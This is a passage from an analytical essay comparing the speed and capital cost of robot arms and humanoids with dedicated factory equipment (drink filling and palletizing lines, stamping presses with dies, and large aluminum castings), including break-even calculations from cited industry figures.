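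A simple gantry could load a test box if the conveyor always delivered tablets to the same spot, so Our Today exaggerates when it claims that programmed automation could not have done the job. But someone would have to design the gantry's grippers and guides for each tablet model. AgiBot says its robot needs no custom tooling, took 36 hours to integrate into the line and needs at most four hours of retraining for a new product.

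A faster machine would also have added little output, because the line's reported peak was 310 tablets an hour, which two G2s could handle with each taking 19 seconds per tablet. These reports don't include AgiBot's price for the G2, but at the $30,000 to $100,000 used for humanoids in the parcel comparison, two would cost $60,000 to $200,000. The earlier estimate for an ordinary arm installation was $78,000 to $186,000. The capital ratio is therefore around 1, and the dedicated equipment might need new tooling within a year.

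### Why people still do the final assembly

Cables are harder for a robot to handle than tablets because they bend and their loose ends are never in quite the same place. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that inserted and soldered three cables on each of 108 electric motors in a working factory. It took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Including safety pauses and slowdowns, the whole run took about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or 172 seconds per motor.

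The robot succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations, or 99.4%. Both failures happened because it registered a cable as fully in place too early. That success rate might be acceptable for a product with three cables, but if a product needed 50 operations of equal difficulty, only about three-quarters of units would be free of errors. At the same rate, almost no phone panels with 1,200 components would be free of errors. Van Gastel puts the acceptable reject rate for placement at below 10 per million, which would leave nearly 99% of such panels without a misplaced component.

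Soft materials cause similar trouble in other industries. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Lou Lingtong, whose company makes sewing robots, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu. He says robots can perform individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

Low volume is at least as big an obstacle to dedicated machines as a task's difficulty. A phone board in van Gastel's example has about 300 components. If the tablets at Longcheer had the same number, a line making 310 an hour would need 93,000 placements an hour. Six Fuji modules could do that for about $650,000, while the 52 arms needed for the same work would cost $4.7 million. But the line would plug in only 310 battery cables an hour, one per tablet. A machine that could plug in 3,000 an hour would sit idle for 90% of the time, and the next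 model might have its connector somewhere else.

The electronics industry created much of the work for placement machines by redesigning its products. Circuit boards replaced wires that workers had soldered by hand, and surface-mount components replaced many parts with pins, largely because machines could place them more easily. Designers could make more of final assembly suitable for machines in the same way, for example by replacing a cable with a rigid connector that joins when two boards are pressed together, or by replacing screws with parts that snap into place. In an economy trying to build its own robots quickly, manufacturers would have a strong reason to design them this way, since robots are full of motors, cables and screws.

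## Drinks: robot arms and filling, packing and palletizing machines

A large can filler works on more than a hundred cans at once while they keep moving, whereas a component placement machine picks up as many as 24 parts at a time but places them one by one. This makes filling an extreme case of the speed gap between dedicated machines and robots. No drinks factory uses a robot arm to fill containers one by one, so the closest comparison is with robots that pour drinks in bars. Palletizing, the stacking of full cases at the end of the line, allows a more direct comparison because factories buy both robots and dedicated machines for it.

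### From empty can to full pallet

Empty cans arrive at the factory on pallets, already printed and open at the top. One machine sweeps them onto a conveyor a layer at a time, and another rinses them with water or air. A rotating screw then spaces the cans to match the filler's valves, and a star-shaped wheel moves them onto a carousel, one under each valve.

The German machine maker Krones says the valve in its beer filler then comes down and seals the top of the can. Gas flushes out the air, and beer flows in past a meter, which closes the valve once the right amount has gone through. The valve then releases the pressure and lifts, and another wheel takes the can to the seamer.

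The seamer puts a lid on the can and folds their edges together in several steps until five layers of material interlock. Krones' *Proprietary can seamer handles up to 135,000 containers per hour* (2025) describes a seamer that works as fast as the company's largest filler. Bottles get a cap instead, and usually a label from another rotating machine. A packer then groups the containers into cases, and a palletizer stacks the cases for the truck.

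### Why a carousel is fast

Each valve fills one can per turn of the carousel, so the output is

cans per hour = 3,600 × number of valves / seconds per turn

Krones sells can fillers with 28 to 182 valves and outputs of 18,000 to 135,000 cans an hour. If each valve fills one can per turn and output rises with carousel size, the largest carousel takes 3,600 × 182 / 135,000 = 4.9 seconds to turn once and the smallest takes 5.6 seconds. Plastech's *KHS can filler processes a broad spectrum of beverages and formats* describes a 60-valve machine from KHS, another German maker, that fills up to 50,000 cans an hour, which means one turn takes 4.3 seconds at top speed.

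A can therefore takes about as long to fill on a small filler as on a large one. The large filler produces more cans per minute because it fills more at once.

Larger cans take longer to fill. At a Coca-Cola plant in Moorabbin, Melbourne, a KHS filler handles 1,500 375-milliliter cans a minute but 1,200 500-milliliter cans, according to PKN Packaging News. The volume it fills per minute is similar, at 563 liters for the smaller cans and 600 for the larger.

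Continuous motion also speeds up filling. Some smaller factories use inline fillers, in which a row of bottles stops under the valves, fills and moves on. Rotary fillers keep the bottles moving as they fill. Rockwell Automation, which supplies controls for filling machines, gives a top speed of 200 bottles a minute for inline machines and 800 or more for rotary ones.

There is a limit to how large carousels can get, and their output grows more slowly than their width. In KHS's data sheet *Innofill Can DVD*, the largest carousel is 3.3 times as wide as the smallest but has only 2.6 times its top output. A wide carousel probably has to turn more slowly to keep drink from spilling out of the open cans. Top speeds have also risen only 50% in half a century, from 90,000 cans an hour on a KHS machine in 1973 to 135,000 on Krones' machine.

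### What a canning line costs

Bottlers often announce both the cost and the speed of a new line. The bottler Coca-Cola Europacific Partners (CCEP) spent A$75 million on a line in Brisbane that can process 120,000 cans an hour, according to Food Processing's *CCEP's $75m canning line boosts production capacity in Brisbane* (2025). Just Drinks reports that the company budgeted £31 million, or $38 million, for a line of the same speed in Wakefield, England. The Moorabbin line cost about $29.7 million and runs at up to 1,700 cans a minute, according to FoodBev. That top speed is presumably for its smallest cans.

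In October 2026, CCEP unveiled a line in Perth that handles 1,500 cans a minute, or 90,000 an hour. It was the main part of an A$39.7 million upgrade described in Food Processing's *CCEP's $39.7m can line upgrade in Perth increases capacity 40%*. A smaller line in India, which handles up to 40,000 cans an hour, cost 1.1 billion rupees (about $12 million), according to Business Standard's *United Breweries to commission Maharashtra canning line for ₹110 crore* (2026).

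The table converts the Australian sums at 68 US cents to the dollar, the rate FoodBev used.

| Line | Cans per hour | Cost | Cost per hourly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisbane | 120,000 | $51 million | $425 |
| Wakefield | 120,000 | $38 million | $317 |
| Moorabbin | 102,000 | $29.7 million | $291 |
| Perth | 90,000 | $27 million | $300 |
| Maharashtra, India | 40,000 | $12 million | $300 |

Four of the five lines cost about $300 per can of hourly capacity. The Indian line is a third as fast as the one in Wakefield and costs about a third as much, so a bottler with lower demand doesn't necessarily pay more per can of capacity. But construction is cheaper in India, and the same line might cost more in England.

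The announced sums cover more than machines. The Brisbane project also expanded water treatment and spread the equipment over five mezzanine levels. Upgrading an older line at the same site to 2,000 cans a minute cost A$22.2 million, according to Food & Drink Business, or $126 per can of hourly capacity. FoodBev reports an A$105.5 million project for a line that fills 640 bottles a minute. That is nearly $1,900 per bottle of hourly capacity, but that sum also covers a 4,200-square-meter hall, a syrup room and new utilities.

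Lines also produce much less in a year than their hourly speed suggests. CCEP expects the Perth line, which runs around the clock only in the peak season, to have a capacity of about 384 million cans a year. That is 49% of what it would produce running nonstop at 1,500 cans a minute. Its capital cost is therefore 7 cents per can of annual capacity. For a brewery line in Asahi Beverages' *New $60m line at Australia's biggest brewery* (2025), the figure is 10 cents, based on up to 400 million cans a year. A factory that ran its line around the clock all year could reduce these figures considerably, if it could sell the extra drinks.

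### Robot bartenders as a stand-in

ADAM is a two-armed robot that makes coffee and cocktails. It can also pour draft beer (Tanksley, *Richtech Robotics Unveils Advanced AI Capabilities*). Richtech Robotics' *ADAM* gives a typical output of 50 to 60 drinks an hour and a maximum of 100 for simple drinks. Fortune (2023) put the price of one in New York at roughly $200,000. Modern Retail (2025) reports a similar figure for a later lease, in which a customer took 25 of the robots for five years for $5.25 million, or $210,000 each.

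A competing two-armed robot, Toni, makes 80 drinks an hour, or up to 250 with an accessory that dispenses drinks faster, according to its Italian maker, Makr Shakr. The table compares both robots with the Wakefield line, assuming that Toni costs the same as ADAM.

| Robot | Drinks per hour | Speed ratio | Capital ratio | Break-even load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM, typical drinks | 60 | 2,000 | 11 | 10% |
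| ADAM, simple drinks | 100 | 1,200 | 6.3 | 16% |
| Toni with accessory | 250 | 480 | 2.5 | 40% |

The line is 1,200 times as fast as an ADAM pouring simple drinks but costs 190 times as much, so its output per dollar of equipment is 6.3 times as high.

A robot bartender is a poor substitute for a factory robot, however, and using one understates robots' output per dollar in some ways and overstates it in others. ADAM takes 36 seconds to make even a simple drink, partly because it makes each one to order. It is also expensive for what it does, since its maker sells few of them and customers pay partly for the show. These prices can fall quickly. MIT Technology Review reported that an early Makr Shakr installation in Las Vegas cost more than $1 million, while a later mass-market version cost $115,000. On the other hand, the comparison favors the robots because the line also rinses, seals,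 packs and stacks the cans.

An ordinary industrial arm would probably do better than ADAM. If it took two seconds to pick up and put down a can and held it under a valve for four seconds, it would fill 600 cans an hour, so matching the Wakefield line would take 200 arms. At $132,000 each, the midpoint of the earlier estimate for an arm installation, they would cost $26.4 million.

That is 70% of the price of the whole line, but the arms would replace only the filler and perhaps the seamer. If those two machines made up a fifth of the line's cost, or $7.6 million, the capital ratio would be 3.5. The one-fifth share is a guess, but the ratio stays above 1 as long as the two machines make up less than 70% of the line's cost.

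An arm could also handle 1,800 cans an hour if it set each can under one of several fixed valves and fetched another while the first filled. Then 67 arms would be enough, at a cost of about $8.8 million plus the valves, and the capital ratio would fall to just over 1. But the arms would only be moving cans to and from the valves, which a screw and two star wheels do more simply.

Toni also needs more floor space than the Australian bottling line for the same output. Each Toni takes up 9.4 square meters. Matching the line's 640 bottles a minute would take 480 Tonis at their normal speed, covering about 4,500 square meters. The hall that houses the entire bottling line is slightly smaller than that.

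Low demand wouldn't help the robots much either. The break-even load is 16%, so ADAMs would need less capital than the Wakefield line if a bottler wanted fewer than about 19,000 cans an hour. But a bottler that small would buy a smaller filler, such as Krones' 28-valve machine or an inline one. Robots would have an advantage only at volumes, such as a bar's, that are too low for even the smallest fillers.

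### Packing cans into cases

At 24 cans per case, the Wakefield line fills 5,000 cases an hour, or 83 a minute. A typical dedicated packer guides the cans into lanes, separates them into blocks of 24 and folds cardboard or film around each block as the block moves.

If each arm took two seconds to put one can into a box, the job would need 67 arms. With a gripper that lifted all 24 cans at once and took four seconds per case, six arms would be enough. But that gripper fits only one arrangement of cans. Each new pack size might need another gripper, so the robot starts to have tooling costs for each product, as a dedicated machine does.

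### Two ways to stack a pallet

A robot palletizer is usually an arm that lifts cases from a conveyor and places them on a pallet. Bastian Solutions, which installs both robotic and conventional palletizers, gives a speed of 8 to 30 cases a minute per robot in *Robotic Palletizing vs. Conventional Automated Palletizing* (2011). The speed depends on the stacking pattern and on whether the arm lifts one case, a row or a whole layer.

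A layer palletizer places a full layer of cases on the pallet at once instead of lifting each case. A conveyor turns the cases to the required angle and runs them against a stop to form a row. A pusher slides each row onto a table until the layer is complete. The plate under the layer then pulls away, and the cases drop gently onto the pallet. In high-level machines, the layers form at a fixed height while the pallet moves up and down below them.

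Bastian Solutions gives top speeds of 15 cases a minute for low-level palletizers and 150 for high-level ones. The low-level figure is out of date, because Rockwell Automation describes a newer floor-level machine that reaches 100. Matt Wicks of Honeywell Intelligrated, which sold both robots and layer palletizers, gives a top speed of 200 for the fastest layer machines. At that speed, a layer palletizer is 6.7 to 25 times as fast as a robot, a ratio far below those for filling. A robot can lift a whole row of cases at once, which narrows the gap.

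Complete robot cells cost $175,000 to $550,000, according to ZONESUN's *Palletizer Machine*, a seller's price guide. Standard Bots' *Robotic palletizing cost*, another seller's guide, lists simpler systems built around a collaborative robot at $60,000 to $160,000. Packaging World reports an old starting price of $60,000 for a basic layer palletizer that handles up to 30 cases a minute.

To handle 83 cases a minute, the Wakefield line would need three robots working at 30 cases a minute each, or six at 15. The complete robot cells would cost between $525,000 and $3.3 million in total. A single high-level palletizer could do the same work, and would give more output per dollar if it cost less than those cells.

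### When factories choose robots

According to Wicks's *Conventional vs. Robotic Palletizing*, robots are very effective for factories with several slow lines, each generally running at under 15 cases a minute. Layer palletizers tend to do better at medium and high speeds. Cisco-Eagle's *Palletizers* (2024) similarly recommends a layer machine for a single product at a steady speed and a robot for a mixture of products.

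The break-even load gives a rough check on Wicks's threshold. Doubling the basic layer palletizer's old price to allow for inflation gives $120,000, or $4,000 for each case per minute. A robot that costs $130,000 and stacks 15 cases a minute comes to about $8,700 on the same measure. The capital ratio is then 2.2 and the break-even load 46%, or about 14 cases a minute. This is close to Wicks's figure, but partly by luck, because the break-even point would rise to 28 if the robot could stack 30 cases a minute.

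A single slow line doesn't use a robot's full capacity, though. At five cases a minute, a factory still needs a whole robot, which costs $130,000, slightly more than the layer machine. The robot saves capital when several lines share it. Three lines running at five cases a minute each could share one robot, while separate layer machines would cost $360,000. One layer machine could also serve all three lines, but it would need extra conveyors to hold each product until there was enough to stack.

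Bastian Solutions similarly advises that a layer palletizer typically costs less when one or two lines feed it, while a robot arm can be cheaper with four or more. A robot arm can usually stack up to four products at once on separate pallets, or 8 to 12 if it moves along a track. A layer palletizer can handle two or three.

Boxed Water, an American company that sells water in cartons, is a good example of a manufacturer that chooses robots. *How Boxed Water and 2 other manufacturers solved end-of-line palletizing* (Kiosow, 2026) reports that its lines peak at two to five cases a minute. At that rate, each line would use at most 17% of the basic layer machine's capacity. One of the company's robots moves between lines, and another stays at the busiest one.

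The company was concerned about maintenance as well as capital per case. Its operations manager, Rick Kulas, didn't want to finance "130 grand for a robot" without technical staff to look after it, so the company pays a monthly fee instead. Formic, which supplies the robots, sponsored the article, so the reported 98% uptime deserves some caution.

Wicks's threshold may also be too low by now. Beverage Industry's *The happy, hybrid palletizer medium* dates his paper to 2011 and quotes another Intelligrated manager saying robots have become cheaper and faster. But not every new robot is faster. In Xinhua's *Robot sorts 600 beverage cases an hour* (2026), robots at a plant in Zhengzhou, China, each handle 10 cases a minute, near the bottom of Bastian Solutions' range. They slow down or pause when people come near, which a robot behind a fence doesn't have to do.

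### Flexibility and floor space

Layer palletizers can be more flexible than robots in some ways. Wicks points out that they push packages along without gripping them, so one machine can handle boxes, trays and film-wrapped bundles. A robot might need a new gripper for a seemingly small change in packaging.

A new stacking pattern can also slow a robot down. An arm is fastest when it lifts several cases together, which works well when they all face the same way. If the cases in a nine-case layer must face different ways, the robot may have to lift them in smaller groups, and Wicks says this often halves its speed. A layer machine turns each case on the conveyor anyway, so it loses little speed. Robots have a clearer advantage with bags and pails. A robot can set a bag down without disturbing its contents, and Wicks reports that arms often handle more than 20 a minute.

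Installers disagree about whether robot arms or layer machines take up less space. Bastian Solutions says robots typically do, while Aetna Group's *Palletizer Technology Over Time* says layer machines usually do, because an arm needs room to swing between the conveyor and the pallet. The answer probably depends on the job. In a factory with several slow lines, one arm surrounded by four pallets can replace a lot of conveyor, but a fast canning line would need three to six arms, each with its own fenced area.

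Some factories combine the two. In one design Wicks describes, a robot turns and positions the cases while they stay on the conveyor, and a layer machine stacks them. Because the robot doesn't lift anything, it can make more than 40 moves a minute. The combination costs more than an ordinary high-speed layer palletizer, so it makes sense mainly for factories that need both high speed and complicated stacking patterns.

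## Car bodies: robot arms, stamping presses and casting machines

A stamping press can't switch products as easily as a component placement machine, because each new car part requires its own set of dies. Dies are heavy metal blocks that squeeze a flat sheet into one shape, and a production set can cost more than $1 million. The number of identical parts a factory makes therefore matters even more for stamping than for filling cans or placing components.

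Robot arms can shape a sheet without dies by pressing on it one point at a time, so they can be compared directly with the press. Tesla provides a less direct comparison because it casts large sections of the car's underbody, or lower structure, that robots would otherwise weld together from dozens of stamped pieces.

### How a press line works

Sheet steel or aluminum arrives in a coil. In BMW's press shop in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a machine cuts the coil into flat pieces called blanks at up to 70 strokes a minute, according to BMW Group's *First North American press shop*. The blanks go through five presses in a row. A crane fits each press with its own die, and a robotic feeder carries the part from one press to the next.

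The first press usually does most of the shaping. A ring clamps the edge of the blank to keep it from wrinkling while the dies close and draw the sheet into the curved shape of a hood or a door. Later presses trim surplus metal from the edge, pierce holes and fold the rims.

BMW Group gives a top speed of 18 strokes a minute. Each panel spends about 17 seconds in the line, but all five presses work at once on different parts, so a finished panel comes out every 3.3 seconds. Other carmakers' lines run at similar speeds. Automotive World reports 20 strokes a minute for a Jaguar Land Rover line in England, and Teslarati quotes Tesla's figure of 16 parts a minute for its factory near Berlin.

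Like canning lines, press lines make much less in a year than their top speed would allow. BMW's shop makes up to 10,000 parts a day, which is 39% of what the line would make running nonstop. The Fabricator's *FCA adds stamping press line at Warren, Mich., plant* describes a $63 million line that can make up to 12,000 parts a day, or about 3.6 million a year. That is $17.50 of equipment for each part made per year. The line's price seems typical, since Gray reports that Fiat Chrysler paid $166 million for three lines at another Michigan plant, or $55 million each.

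### What the dies add

Workers can change the dies on the Warren line in about four minutes, so one line can make many different panels in batches and spread the cost of the presses across them. But each type of panel needs its own dies, and a carmaker has to pay for them whether it makes a hundred panels or a million.

The cheapest dies are zinc ones for prototypes. Cooper, Rossie and Gutowski collected prices from a Michigan die-maker for *An Environmental and Cost Analysis of Stamping Sheet Metal Parts*. A set for one large panel cost $39,000 to $53,500 and would probably need replacing after 1,000 parts. The set took about 246 hours to make, or three weeks at two shifts a day. Half that time went to design and try-out, in which workers make practice parts and grind the dies by hand until they fit together.

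Production dies are usually iron or steel. They last much longer than zinc dies, but they take longer to make and cost far more, partly because several presses in the line each need a set. *Machina Labs uses robotics, AI to customize automotive body manufacturing* (Demaitre, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Ed Mehr, as saying that new dies take from three months to a year. Bordeenithikasem and Raeisinia (2025), in *Advanced Manufacturing*, say that doing without dies could save more than $1 million per part design. Mehr, Bordeenithikasem and Raeisinia all work for a company that sells an alternative to dies, so they have a reason to quote high figures. The estimates below use $1 million for a full production set, then show the effect of a higher cost.

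With dies included, the capital per panel on a press line is

k = $17.50 + D / N

where D is the cost of the dies and N is the number of that panel the factory makes in a year.

### How robot arms form a sheet

Machina Labs, a California company founded in 2019, forms sheet metal with ordinary industrial robot arms. Its machine, the RoboCraftsman, holds a sheet in a rigid frame between two arms that travel on rails. The arms press blunt tools against opposite sides of the sheet and follow a path that software calculates from the design, deepening the shape layer by layer.

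Metal springs back a little when the tools move on, so the first part is usually close to the right shape but outside tolerance. An arm swaps its tool for a laser scanner and measures the part, and the software corrects the tool path for the next attempt. Once the shape is right, the arms switch to cutting tools and trim the part from the surrounding sheet. Mehr says a customer can have a first part within hours of finishing the design.

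The arms need no dies because they apply force to one small spot at a time. A press bends a large area at once, which takes much more force. In *Rapid Freeform Sheet Metal Forming* (Kiridena, Verma and colleagues, 2018), a study by Ford, Boeing and two universities, a press needed 750 tons of force to form a truck hood. The study also tested the point-by-point method on a machine with two opposing tools whose tips were about a centimeter wide.

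### Why the arms are so slow

A press forms a whole panel in one stroke, so a larger panel needs a stronger press but hardly any more time. A robot's tool has to travel over the whole surface in closely spaced passes. Ignoring turns and pauses, the forming time is

t = A / (s × v)

where A is the area of the panel, s the distance between passes and v the speed of the tool. If a panel has an area of 1.5 square meters and the passes are 0.5 millimeters apart, the tool has to travel 3 kilometers.

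| Tool speed | Basis | Forming time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | Used by Kiridena and colleagues for some test panels | 8.3 hours |
| 0.3 m/s | Top travel speed of their machine | 2.8 hours |
| 1 m/s | Advertised for a newer machine, the Figur G15 | 50 minutes |

The last speed comes from Desktop Metal, which describes the G15 as a purpose-built forming machine, not a robot arm. That speed is at least plausible, because Manufactur3D reports that a vintage-car workshop formed 15 aluminum panels on a G15 in under ten hours, or less than 40 minutes each on average.

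Measured times can be much longer. Kiridena and colleagues report that a steel cone 30 centimeters across took 135 minutes, including 110 minutes of forming. The truck hood had about 30 times the cone's area, so forming it at the same rate would have taken 55 hours. The press formed it in 12 seconds, within a cycle of 2.8 minutes that included loading and unloading. A car factory's press line is faster, at 3.3 seconds per panel.

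Wider spacing between passes saves time but leaves visible ridges. Ford's engineers had this problem on a Mustang hood, where passes at equal steps in depth ended up far apart on the shallow parts of the surface. They wrote software that adds passes only where the surface is shallow, which improves the finish without slowing work on steep areas.

Using more arms on each panel would hardly change the capital per panel either. Four pairs could in principle finish a panel in a quarter of the time, but they would cost nearly four times as much because, unlike the valves on a can filler, they would share little equipment.

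### The price of a robot cell

None of these articles gives a price for a RoboCraftsman, but Machina's fundraising sets a rough ceiling. Aerospace & Defense Technology reports that the company raised $124 million in its latest round, enough to develop a factory with up to 50 cells. Even if all the money went on 50 cells, each would cost less than $2.5 million. According to Robotics 24/7's *Machina Labs raises $124M to scale manufacturing infrastructure for defense, advanced mobility*, a significant portion of the money, but not all of it, will go toward the factory.

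Two ordinary arm installations at the top of the earlier range would cost $372,000 without the rails, frame or extra tools, which gives a lower bound for the cost of a cell. The estimates below assume that a cell costs $1 million and takes four hours per panel, with 2.8 hours for forming and the rest for loading, scanning and trimming. A cell that runs around the clock for 300 days a year then makes 1,800 panels, which works out to $556 of capital per panel of annual output.

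Given Machina's plans, four hours doesn't seem too pessimistic. The company expects its 50 cells to make thousands of assemblies a year. If that means 5,000 assemblies with ten panels each, each cell would make 1,000 panels a year, although it would also do some of the machining, welding and assembly.

### Where the order reverses

One press line makes as many panels as 2,000 of these cells, so the speed ratio is 2,000. The capital ratio depends on how many copies of each panel the factory needs. The table assumes that other products keep both the cells and the press line busy the rest of the time.

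| Copies of one panel per year | Robot cells | Capital per panel, robots | Capital per panel, press line and dies | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | $556 | $10,018 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | $556 | $118 | 4.7 |
| 300,000 | 167 | $556 | $21 | 27 |

At 100 panels a year, the press line requires 18 times as much capital as the robots, nearly all of it for dies. At 300,000 a year, the robots require 27 times as much as the press line. The two methods require equal capital at about 1,900 panels a year.

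The exact crossover depends on the assumed numbers:

| Time per panel | Crossover with $1 million dies | Crossover with $3 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,200 panels a year | 24,700 panels a year |
| 4 hours | 1,900 | 5,600 |
| 10 hours | 730 | 2,200 |

Even in the case most favorable to the robots, the crossover is far below the volume of a popular car. With one-hour panels and $3 million dies, the robots would still need five times as much capital at 300,000 a year.

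In published cost studies, the break-even point also depends on speed. In one that Kiridena and colleagues summarize, point-by-point forming of a shallow pan was cheaper than stamping for up to 200 parts. When the researchers doubled the tool's speed and made its steps 2.5 times as large, so that it finished its path in a fifth of the time, the break-even point rose fivefold, to 1,000 parts. These totals are lower than the yearly volumes above because the studies include wages and other running costs, and often compare the process with cheap dies.

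Cheap dies also weaken the robots' advantage at low volumes. A zinc set for the truck hood cost $47,000, or $470 per panel at 100 panels a year. Cooper and colleagues price a suitable hydraulic press at $2.5 million, which adds only about $16 per hood at 2.8 minutes each. The total of $486 is less than the robots' $556, though it leaves out trimming equipment. With zinc dies, the crossover comes at around 87 panels a year, far below 1,900. That is 435 panels over five years, which fits Kiridena and colleagues' finding that the methods cost the same at hundreds of parts.

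The robots' advantage is therefore most secure when a customer needs only a few dozen parts or can't wait three weeks for dies. Machina's business is roughly in this range. Mehr describes "hundreds of units per design" at one of its factories, and the company makes replacement panels for old military aircraft. It is also learning to supply custom body panels for a few thousand vehicles in a pilot project with Toyota.

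### Enough panels for a whole car

A carmaker that can't share a press line with other products has to buy the whole line even if it makes few cars. Tesla said in 2023 that its press line near Berlin stamped 13 different body parts. If each part were as large as the panel above, the Warren line could supply all 13 for 277,000 cars a year. The line and 13 sets of dies would cost $76 million. Matching that output would take 2,000 robot cells, which would cost $2 billion.

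The break-even load is 3.8% of the line's capacity, or about 10,500 cars a year. Above that, a factory would need less capital if it bought the whole press line, even if the line sat idle most of the time. Buying a few slower presses instead could lower the threshold further.

Robots would also take up more space than the presses, although Mehr argues the opposite. He says dies fill two-thirds of the floor in stamping plants, and carmakers may keep them for up to 15 years to make spare parts. But Machina's planned factory has 200,000 square feet for 50 cells, or 4,000 square feet per cell. At that density, 2,000 cells would need 8 million square feet. The largest stamping plant in the world has nearly 3 million, according to Gray. Machina's factory includes room for welding and assembly, so forming alone would need less space, but probably still more than the stamping plant.

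A young industrial base needs small numbers of many different parts, perhaps 200 curved covers for one kind of pump and 50 ducts for one kind of furnace. Robots could start making those parts at once, with little capital. In many cases, designers could also avoid curved parts, since standard bending tools can turn flat sheet into boxes and brackets without dies for each design. As production of any one machine grew into the thousands, dies would become worthwhile, and the robots could make parts for newer designs.

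Robot forming still depends on people. Machina's 50-cell factory will have about 150 workers, which Mehr says is nearly as many as a factory without robots. Robot forming also works better for some materials and shapes than others. Ford's machine lost accuracy with sheets thicker than 1.5 millimeters, and the team's attempt to form titanium failed, though Machina says its process can form it.

### One casting instead of many welded parts

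Tesla began using very large castings for the rear underbody of its Model Y in 2019. The casting machine clamps two halves of a steel mold together with a force of 6,000 tons or more, and a piston injects molten aluminum. The metal fills the mold almost instantly but takes much longer to cool. S&P Global Mobility estimated in 2023 that a cycle took 120 to 150 seconds, about 40 times as long as the interval between panels on a press line.

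The machine is still productive because each casting replaces many parts. CleanTechnica (2023) reports that the front and rear castings together replaced 171 parts, removed 1,600 welds and made 300 robots unnecessary. Munro & Associates, which takes cars apart to study how they are made, counts 172 parts and also 1,600 welds.

Counts for the rear casting alone vary more. Tesla executives said it replaced 120 pieces, according to Torque News, but Tesla gives a figure of more than 70 in its account of the Berlin factory. S&P Global Mobility attributes all 171 parts to the rear. About 170 is probably the total for both castings, and the smaller numbers probably depend on which brackets and reinforcements each source counts.

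The figure of 300 robots is harder to confirm. Core77 cites a Reuters report of hundreds, while Torque News mentions only "several". As a rough check, a factory making 300,000 cars a year would need 480 million of these welds. If each took four seconds, including time lost while car bodies moved into place, they would take about 100 robots working 5,400 hours a year. Other robots would load and hold the parts or apply glue. So 300 is possible, but looks like an upper estimate.

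### Capital for an underbody

S&P Global Mobility estimates that a 6,000-ton casting machine can make 100,000 to 150,000 castings a year, assuming it runs 16 to 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, and 90% of the castings are good. At the middle of that range, making front and rear castings for 300,000 cars a year takes five machines. If those five machines replace 300 robots, each replaces 60.

The prices in this comparison are less certain than the speeds. The estimates are based on assumed prices of $11 million for a casting machine with its furnace and trimming equipment, and $2 million for each mold. Each machine has one mold in use and one spare, for a total of $15 million.

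For the welded underbody, robots cost $132,000 each, the midpoint of the range given earlier for an installation. The factory also has to stamp the underbody's 171 parts. Most are much smaller than a hood, so the estimated cost per part is $100,000 for dies and $50,000 for a share of the presses, or about $26 million altogether.

| Method | Equipment for 300,000 cars a year | Total cost | Capital per underbody |
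|---|---|---|---|
| Welded, high estimate | 300 robots, dies and presses | $65 million | $220 |
| Welded, low estimate | 100 robots, dies and presses | $39 million | $130 |
| Cast, 135 seconds per part | 5 machines and 10 molds | $75 million | $250 |
| Cast, 75 seconds per part | 3 machines and 6 molds | $45 million | $150 |

The shorter casting time comes from the blog of Shop4Tesla, a parts seller, which reports that Tesla cut its rear casting time from 180 seconds to 75. The blog is a weak source for such a large improvement.

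The capital ratio ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, so casting doesn't clearly save money on equipment at high volume. With the highest estimate for the robots, casting breaks even if each of the five machines costs $13 million, including its molds. With only 100 robots, the break-even price falls to about $8 million.

Casting has other savings that the table leaves out. Torque News reports that Tesla's executives credited casting with making the body shop 70% smaller. A smaller shop needs a smaller building, fewer conveyors and less maintenance. Casting also leaves fewer joints to inspect and fewer parts to store and move.

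Lower volumes can favor casting, the opposite of what happened with panels. In a factory that makes only 30,000 cars a year, one casting machine could make both sections with two molds, at a total cost of $15 million, or $500 per car. The welded version might need only 30 robots, but it would still need dies for all 171 parts, bringing its total to about $22 million, or $730 per car. Casting costs less here, even though the machine is more specialized than the robots, because it needs two sets of tooling instead of 171. This result depends heavily on the assumed price of small dies, and a factory that could buy standard brackets would pay less for the welded version.

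Molds also wear out, because their surface heats and cools with each casting and eventually cracks. If a mold lasts 100,000 castings, making 300,000 cars a year would use up six molds, costing $12 million, or $40 per car. Capital per unit leaves out this running cost, but a self-reproducing industrial base would still need toolmakers to replace the molds.

### Where carmakers have adopted or dropped large castings

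Chinese manufacturers quickly followed Tesla. S&P Global Mobility lists single-piece rear floors in the NIO ET5 and Zeekr 009, and both front and rear castings in the Xpeng G6. These companies bought the castings from suppliers instead of running the casting machines themselves. A supplier can combine orders from several carmakers to fill a machine's capacity, as electronics manufacturers do.

Combining orders is harder with castings, because changing a mold takes hours to days, compared with about four minutes to change the dies at Warren. A supplier that changed molds often would lose a lot of production, so it needs enough machines to keep each one making the same part for a long time.

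Limited capacity may also explain why Tesla didn't use a large casting in the new Model 3 it launched in China in 2023. Its Shanghai factory had three or four casting machines, all busy with the Model Y, and S&P Global Mobility saw no spare land for more machines and no plans to add any. Welding the Model 3 from stamped parts let Tesla build it without waiting for another casting machine, which takes several months to make and adjust.

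Quality and repair are further obstacles. A large casting can warp as it cools, so the factory has to scan every one. At a 90% yield, making 600,000 good castings means rejecting about 67,000. The factory can melt down the rejects but can't recover the machine time spent on them. A faulty stamping wastes only one small piece if inspectors catch it before welding. After a crash, a workshop may be able to replace one damaged stamping, while damage to a large casting can be impossible to repair.

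Changing the design is slow too. CleanTechnica reports that validating a design takes six months to a year with a metal mold and two to three months with sand molds. Sand works for trial castings because workers can reshape it cheaply, but each sand mold makes only one part. A carmaker can test a design in sand and order the metal mold once it is satisfied, but any later change still requires altering or replacing the metal mold.

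Most factories that use large castings also keep their presses and welding robots. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility forecast that castings might displace 15% to 20% of traditional body stampings by 2030. That year, Tesla's factory near Berlin still used more than 600 robots to weld stampings and castings together. An established carmaker that adopts large castings therefore has to run two production systems, and it has already bought the robots it no longer needs.

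Shop4Tesla reports that Tesla has since stopped using a separate front casting in the Model Y, so that factories around the world can build the same body with fewer unique parts. It kept the rear casting and reduced its weight from 67 kilograms to 60. The casting machines that made the front sections can take molds for other parts, but the old molds are useful only as spares or scrap. When a design change eliminates a welding robot's task, the robot needs new programs and fixtures, but it can often start on the next model much sooner than a casting machine can.

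## Robots that load and unload dedicated machines

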